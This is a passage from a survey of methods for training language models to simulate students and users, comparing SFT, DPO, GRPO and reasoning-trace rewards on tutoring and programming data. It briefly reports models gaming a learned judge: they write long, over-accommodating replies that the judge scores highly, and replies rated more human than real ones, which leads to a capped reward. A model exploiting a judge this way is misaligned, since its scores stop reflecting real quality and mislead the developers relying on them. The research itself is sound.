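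Exploration bonuses encourage the model to try replies it would not normally write. Foster and colleagues discuss XPO, a version of online DPO that adds such a bonus to its training objective. In the linear model, the number of scored replies XPO needs does not depend on coverage, but nobody knows an efficient way to minimise its objective. Foster and colleagues also prove that any algorithm in their framework must draw on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples from the model, up to the same limit. A bonus can therefore reduce the number of replies a judge has to score, which matters when scoring is expensive, but the model must still generate many samples to find a reply it hardly ever writes.

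Other methods make the task easier during training. In Liao and colleagues' method, a model that fails on every attempt writes a hint based on a reference solution and tries again with the hint in context. If it still fails, the next hint reveals more. The model gets no hints in the final test. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, but training one of the models took 2.3 times as long. A lighter version, which adjusts the hints only once per pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and improved accuracy somewhat less.

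Giving the model the beginning of a solution works in a similar way. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the length of this beginning to set the difficulty. The model completes the solution and the reward depends on the whole text, but the model trains only on the part it wrote. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. *POPE* (2026) uses a short opening that lets the model succeed at least once, and mixes equal numbers of problems with and without this help. The model gradually learned to solve some of the hard problems without it.

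Partial solutions are harder to use for simulated students, because most student turns are only a few words long. If a student answers the question $-3-5$ with "i think 2", the opening "i think" barely helps the model find the mistake, and adding "2" gives it away. A hint that the student tends to lose track of minus signs could be more useful.

A model that first solves a maths problem with a hint can learn to solve it without one, because the problem contains all the information needed. But the dialogue may not contain enough information to predict the student's mistake. If the hint is the only source of that information, the model will probably fail again when the hint is removed.

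Developers could also guarantee a success in each group by including the recorded turn. Liao and colleagues tested a comparable method, LUFFY, which replaces one of the model's own solutions with a correct one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 60.6 |

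These are average accuracies on the six benchmarks, in per cent. LUFFY slightly outperformed GRPO on one model but left the other two worse than before training. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in writing style between the model being trained and the model that wrote the examples. Recorded student turns may cause fewer problems, because they are short and the SFT model has already learned to imitate their style.

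### Holding on to a misconception

Two studies of simulated students compared offline DPO with an online method, and they reached different results. The first is the work of Do and colleagues, who trained simulated students to give up a misconception only when feedback addressed it. They measured this with the Selective Flip Score:

$$\text{SFS}=F_T-\tfrac12(F_M+F_G).$$

$F_T$ is the share of cases in which the student switches to the correct answer after targeted feedback. $F_M$ is the share after feedback about a different misconception, and $F_G$ is the share after the student is told only that the answer is wrong. A perfect student would score 1, and one that always switches would score 0. The prompted models scored close to 0.

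Do and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the multiple-choice questions from Eedi and on Malrule, a set of arithmetic problems with rule-based errors. SFT on about 7,100 synthetic replies for Malrule and 6,000 for Eedi raised the score as follows:

| Model | Malrule | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +0.555 | +0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.447 | +0.090 |

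The researchers then applied DPO and GRPO separately to the SFT models. In GRPO, each model wrote four replies per prompt. After targeted feedback, a reply received a reward of 1 for switching to the correct answer and −1 for not switching. After either of the other two kinds of feedback, it received −0.5 for switching and 0.5 for not switching. With equal numbers of each kind, the expected reward is two thirds of the Selective Flip Score, so GRPO trained directly on the quantity they later measured.

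DPO usually changed little, while GRPO achieved the highest scores overall. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, GRPO increased correct switching after targeted feedback without increasing it after feedback about a different misconception. For Llama on Eedi, correct switching increased after both kinds of feedback, but the overall score still improved.

Running SFT before GRPO probably mattered. Before SFT, Qwen3 switched to the correct answer 94 per cent of the time on Eedi when the feedback addressed a different misconception. If not switching counts as success, its success rate was 6 per cent, almost the same as the 8B student model's rate on Errors. At that rate, all the replies in a group of four would have failed about 78 per cent of the time. SFT trained Qwen3 on another model's successful replies, which made success common enough for GRPO to build on.

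The study does not isolate the effect of online sampling, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the chosen replies for DPO, while GRPO learned from the model's own replies. DPO also had only 1,824 pairs for Qwen3 and 2,011 for Llama, and several pairs could share the same rejected reply. Each test set had about 200 problems, which gives the score a standard error of up to about 0.04, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

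Do and colleagues left generic feedback out of the DPO data because the SFT models already handled it almost perfectly, leaving too few failures to use as rejected replies. A shortage of failures would also limit GRPO. If a model failed only 2 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of groups of four replies would contain both successes and failures. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes how GRPO stalls on problems that a model almost always solves.

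### Simulating novice programmers

The second comparison favoured offline DPO. In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026) trained models to reproduce how beginners revise a Python program. They treated each attempt as a turn in a dialogue, with the automatic grader's feedback as the reply. They trained on 1,762 sequences of attempts from 448 students and tested on 1,000 from a later semester.

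Both replies in each DPO pair were real student submissions, so the pairs did not depend on the SFT model's success rate. The chosen reply was the student's next attempt, and the rejected reply was that student's first later attempt with a different grade. For example, if a student's next program passed three of eight tests and a later one passed all eight, the model learned to prefer the program that passed three.

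The online method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model wrote four programs at each selected point, and each received one of four rewards:

- 2 if its structure exactly matched the student's next program;
- 1 if it did not match but earned the same grade;
- −1 if it failed to compile;
- 0 otherwise.

In the test, each model continued a student's work for up to five attempts. "Coverage" here means the share of the student's attempts for which the model produced a counterpart, and is unrelated to coverage in the theory above. It drops when the model solves the task before the student does. Grade proximity is 1 when the model's program earns the same grade as the student's, and CodeBLEU measures how similar the code is.

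| Model | Training | Coverage | Grade proximity | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | SFT | 0.922 | 0.782 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3 4B | DPO | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3 4B | DAPO | 0.859 | 0.781 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 0.921 | 0.793 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3 8B | DPO | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3 8B | DAPO | 0.919 | 0.796 | 0.709 |

The clearest difference is in coverage at 4B. The DPO model missed 1.8 per cent of the students' attempts by finishing too early, compared with 7.8 per cent for SFT and 14.1 per cent for DAPO. The other differences are small, and Koutcheme and colleagues ran no statistical tests. They also calculated grade proximity and CodeBLEU only for the attempts each model reached, so the models were not all judged on the same attempts.

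The design of the pairs may explain much of DPO's lead. Students usually improve, so the rejected program was often closer to a full solution than the chosen one. DPO therefore directly trained the model not to progress too quickly. In DAPO, a correct program that came too early earned 0, the same as an incorrect program with the wrong grade. Penalising early solutions might have improved DAPO's coverage without changing the sampling.

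Koutcheme and colleagues suggest two other causes. To save computation, they used only two points from each sequence for DAPO, about 3,500 in all, while DPO could use every point that had a suitable pair. Sequences averaged 22 attempts, so DPO could have had up to ten times as many points. The models also wrote their programs without reasoning first, and Koutcheme and colleagues say online methods typically rely on such reasoning.

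## Does reasoning before the reply help?

A model can reason before it replies by writing a trace, a passage about what the speaker believes or intends. The other person in the dialogue sees only the reply. Scarlatos and colleagues named reasoning as a possible remedy for their sparse reward, and Koutcheme and colleagues suspected that the lack of it held back their online training. Some evidence suggests that training a model to reason about recorded human turns makes it more realistic, but existing reasoning models prompted to act as a student have mostly solved the problem correctly.

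### How a trace can make a rare reply likely

Suppose that a tutor asks for 1/2 + 1/4 and the student answers 2/6, having added the numerators and then the denominators. If $z$ is a trace, the probability of a reply is a sum over all the traces the model might write first:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

The probabilities below are invented.

| What the trace says about the student | Probability of the trace | Probability of "2/6" after it | Product |
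|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a common denominator | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Adds tops and bottoms | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Makes some other mistake | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The success rate is the total of the last column, 4.7 per cent. Writing a trace does not raise this rate by itself, since the model must still produce the right one. But if training raised the probability of the second trace to 25 per cent and lowered that of the first by the same amount, the success rate would be 22.7 per cent.

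The misconception may be easier to learn than the answer because the same trace fits many questions. On 2/3 + 1/5, this student would answer 3/8. That answer shares little text with 2/6, but the trace is identical, so one success could help the model on other turns. The trace also lets the model work out a wrong answer in steps.

The model writes its reasoning trace from the dialogue alone, so the trace cannot add information about the student. If nothing in the dialogue suggests that the student adds denominators, the model can at best write traces describing that error in proportion to how common such students are. The student profiles in *Who Am I?* are also intermediate text, but they draw on earlier records, so they can supply information the dialogue lacks.

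### Why prompting a reasoning model is not enough

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which favours traces like the first in the table. If that trace had a probability of 99 per cent and the other two half a per cent each, the success rate would fall to 0.56 per cent. This would explain why the prompted reasoning model of Scarlatos and colleagues scored only 0.0088 on Errors.

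Do and colleagues found that models can explain a misconception without keeping to it. In one test, each model first explained the wrong answer it was supposed to have given. Several models, especially the stronger ones, wrote coherent explanations that matched the misconception, but abandoned them and solved the problem once they received feedback. The thinking version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did this even when the feedback addressed a different misconception. It once corrected itself by noting that absolute values cannot be negative, which the feedback had not mentioned.

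*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* tests whether models can continue someone else's flawed reasoning. Each model received a wrong solution without its final answer and an instruction to continue it without correcting anything. The prompted models also saw five worked examples. The table gives percentages of the 587 test solutions.

| Model | Reached the student's wrong answer | Reached the correct answer | Reached another answer |
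|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.7 | 70.7 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8 | 38.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 60.6 | 24.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning effort | 61.7 | 22.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT | 70.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

More reasoning effort made almost no difference to GPT-OSS, so reasoning does not always move a model towards the correct answer. The model's training seems to matter more. The small Llama model rarely corrected the student, but it had the advantage of training on 2,220 solutions from the same dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote the "student" solutions, so the result does not show how well the Llama model would follow a real student.

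A prompt can help if it makes the model commit to a mistake before replying, as the predict-then-write method of Jiang and colleagues does.

### Where the traces come from

Tutoring records contain what students wrote but not what they were thinking. *MIMESIS* (2026), which describes a simulator of users talking to AI agents, points out that training only on the replies may even make the model stop reasoning. The training text goes straight from the context to the reply, so the model learns to do the same. There are four main ways to supply the missing reasoning.

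The simplest method is to sample reasoning traces and keep those that lead to the right reply. STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, did this for problems with known answers. The model wrote several solutions, trained on the successful ones and repeated the process. For a simulated student, the "right" reply is the recorded mistake. At a success rate of 4.7 per cent, a developer would need 48 samples for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

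STaR also used problems the model could not solve. It gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. A developer can likewise show a model the student's recorded turn and ask what the student was thinking. Several simulators from 2026 start from traces or annotations added to real dialogues. *TRACER* (2026), for instance, first trains a model to write a rationale, a score for the user's intent and then the reply, and then uses reinforcement learning on whole conversations.

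The third way is preference training on traces. The model writes several traces, each with a reply, and a judge scores only the replies. A trace that led to the student's error becomes the chosen text, and one that did not becomes the rejected text. DPO then trains on the trace and the reply together. The trace is usually much longer, so it contributes most of the tokens in the loss. This could help the model learn the misconception, but it could also teach it irrelevant habits of wording. GRPO can use the same scores online. Both methods need a success and a failure on the same turn, and in the example four samples would include both only 17 per cent of the time.

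A developer can reward a reasoning trace for making the recorded reply more probable. The model does not have to produce that reply, because it can calculate the probability of any text it is given.

| Method | Does it need a sampled success? |
|---|---|
| Keep traces that lead to the recorded error | Yes |
| Write a trace from the recorded reply | No |
| Compare traces by whether their replies match the error | Yes, and a failure on the same turn |
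| Reward traces that make the recorded reply more probable | No |

### Traces written with the answer in view

Showing the model the recorded reply solves the shortage of successes, but the resulting trace may be a poor explanation. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* gives an example in which Julia buys some spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. She bought 10, but the student answered 4. Claude Sonnet 4 worked out 10, then subtracted 6 without a good reason to reach 4. Training on such traces would teach a model to solve the problem and then change the correct answer to a wrong one.

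The researchers generated 26,584 traces for known wrong answers. A judge gave 67.3 per cent of them the top score for realism and 23.8 per cent the bottom score, which covers cases like Julia's spoons. Without their final line, only 42.9 per cent of the traces led the fine-tuned Llama model back to the intended wrong answer. This test probably rejects some good traces, because the Llama model recovered the wrong answer from only about 70 per cent of the original solutions.

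A wrong answer can also have several explanations. After filtering, 1,848 questions had at least one usable trace, and 52.6 per cent of these had two or more based on different misconceptions. This ambiguity need not spoil the training, provided that traces appear in the right proportions:

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,P(z\mid x,y)=P(z\mid x).$$

If the reasoning traces for each reply reflect how often real students reason that way, training on many recorded replies teaches the model how common each misconception is in a given context. But a language model's guesses about that reasoning may favour tidy, familiar misconceptions over misread digits and half-remembered rules.

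### Rewarding traces that predict the recorded reply

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, tested the probability-based reward on everyday conversations. For each context, their model wrote 16 traces. The gradient of their objective, which training follows upwards, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)+\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)-b\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\Big].$$

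The first part trains the model to write the recorded reply $y^\star$ after the trace, much as SFT does. The second makes a trace more probable if it predicts the recorded reply better than the baseline $b$, which is computed from the other traces in the group.

This reward, like the one for the profile writer in *Who Am I?*, can rank traces even when every sampled reply would fail. Suppose the probability of "2/6" after each of four traces is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2 per cent. If the model sampled one reply after each trace, "2/6" would appear in only about one in 40 such groups of four. But the log probabilities differ, and normalising them as GRPO does gives the last trace an advantage of 1.69, almost the same as the 1.73 for a single success among four.

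However, the reward, like the SFT loss, covers the whole reply, so a trace could score well by predicting the student's casual wording while missing the mistake.

The objective may also discourage the model from committing to one misconception. It averages the logarithm of the reply's probability over traces, and this average cannot exceed the logarithm of the total probability. For the three traces in the fraction example, the average is −6.42, while the total probability is 4.7 per cent, whose logarithm is −3.06. A single trace that listed the likely mistakes without choosing one could leave "2/6" at 4.7 per cent and score −3.06. The objective therefore rewards weighing the possible mistakes more than picking one at random. That helps prediction, but a tutor may need a simulated student that holds one misconception throughout a dialogue.

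Gandhi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 11,118 dialogues. They compared this reward with SFT and with a judge that scored similarity to the real reply. The win rate is how often people preferred the model's reply to the real one.

| Training | Reasoning | Average log probability of real replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
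| Judge's score | No | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score | Yes | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real reply | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Reasoning improved the predictions when the reward came from the real reply, but made them much worse when it came from the judge. The judge's scores rose during training, and rose further with reasoning, because the models learned to write long, over-accommodating replies that the judge scored highly. The benefit of reasoning is clearest in the log probabilities. The 2.5-point lead over SFT in win rate could easily be chance, since the comparison used only 100 samples.

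The judge in that study also had only 3 billion parameters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, got better results with a 397-billion-parameter judge. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on traces written with the recorded reply in view, then trained it with GRPO. The judge compared the real reply with the model's and rated from 1 to 7 which one the user was more likely to have written. The reward was capped at a score of 5 because, in early trials, the model had produced replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

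When people then tried to pick out the real reply, they chose the GRPO model's reply 57 per cent of the time in chat, compared with 49 per cent for the model before GRPO. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50 and 41 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tried the probability-based reward, which did worse than the judge-based ones in automatic tests. But they left out the part of the objective that trains the reply, because training was more stable without it, so this did not fully test Gandhi and colleagues' method.

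All the models that Wang and colleagues trained wrote a reasoning trace before replying, so their results show the effect of the reward, not of reasoning. Their reward also suits a different goal, because a believable mistake that this student did not make could fool the judge but would still score 0 on Errors.

### Learning from invented mistakes

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models to reason incorrectly without using any recorded student errors. Their method, MISTAKE, starts with maths questions and correct answers:

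1. A language model invents three wrong answers to a question.
2. A second model infers a misconception that could explain each one.
3. A student model receives the question and the misconception, reasons step by step and chooses an answer.
4. If this answer matches the invented one, the example gets extra weight in training. If it is the correct answer, the example is dropped.
5. Both the misconception model and the student model train on the results, and the process repeats for four rounds.

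The check in step 4 tests whether the misconception leads to the answer. For example, the invented answer 17 to a question about the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 might come from believing that the range is the largest number. A student model with that misconception should also answer 17. A vague misconception, such as not knowing how to find the range, could lead to many answers, so it would often fail the check.

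Ross and Andreas used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,857 multiple-choice questions from Eedi, with 15 per cent held out for testing. The student model received a misconception written by an expert and had to choose the matching wrong answer from four options. MISTAKE raised its accuracy from 40.8 to 44.4 per cent, averaged over five runs. The improvement of about 9 per cent that Ross and Andreas report is relative. GPT-4.1 reached 66.3 per cent without MISTAKE, even though it answered 92.4 per cent of the questions correctly when asked to solve them.

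The invented answers also became more realistic. Initially, 22.6 per cent matched one of the wrong options experts had written for the same question, compared with 37.1 per cent of the simulated answers that passed the check. The method could therefore supply training examples for mistakes that the SFT model rarely makes.

For a tutoring dialogue, though, the test leaves out the hardest step, in which the simulated student chooses a misconception. It measures only how well a model turns a known misconception into an answer, which is $\pi(y\mid x,z)$ in the formula. MISTAKE's other model infers misconceptions, but only after seeing the wrong answer. Every version of the student model reasoned before answering, so the gain also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

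### Simulated programmers with and without traces

Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) make a more direct comparison in *INSIDE the Student's Mind*. They trained models to predict a student's next attempt at a Python exercise, using 6,911 submissions from 445 students at the University of California, Berkeley. One version of each model learned to write only the code, while the other learned to write an internal monologue first. GPT-5 wrote the training monologues after seeing each student's actual next attempt.

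The test used students from another semester. The table shows the distance between the distributions of simulated and real test-pass rates. A distance of 0.15 means the simulated pass rates would have to shift by 15 percentage points on average to match the real ones.

| Model and method | Problems seen in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, prompted to reason | 0.61 | 0.53 |
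| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted to reason | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT on code | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT on monologues and code | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Asking the prompted models to reason did not make them more realistic, and they still passed far more tests than students did. Training on monologues reduced the distance from 0.15 to 0.05 on familiar problems. On new problems, SFT on code alone was already very close, and the monologues made the match slightly worse. Two other Qwen models showed the same pattern. Niousha and colleagues suggest that more of the real submissions to the new problems were successful, which left less room for improvement. The monologues may also have helped the models learn the typical mistakes on particular exercises, which would be of little use elsewhere.

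Matching the overall distribution is also easier than matching individual students. If half the students fail a test, a model that fails it half the time gets a perfect score, even if it fails when simulating the wrong students. Niousha and colleagues therefore also checked what share of the changes described in a monologue appeared in the real student's next attempt. On familiar problems, the trained models scored between 49 and 52 per cent and the best prompted model scored 49.6 per cent, so training on monologues brought little improvement on this measure.

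GPT-5's original monologues scored 95 per cent on a sample of the training data, because GPT-5 had seen what the student did next. The trained models wrote theirs without knowing this, and about half of the changes they described did not happen.
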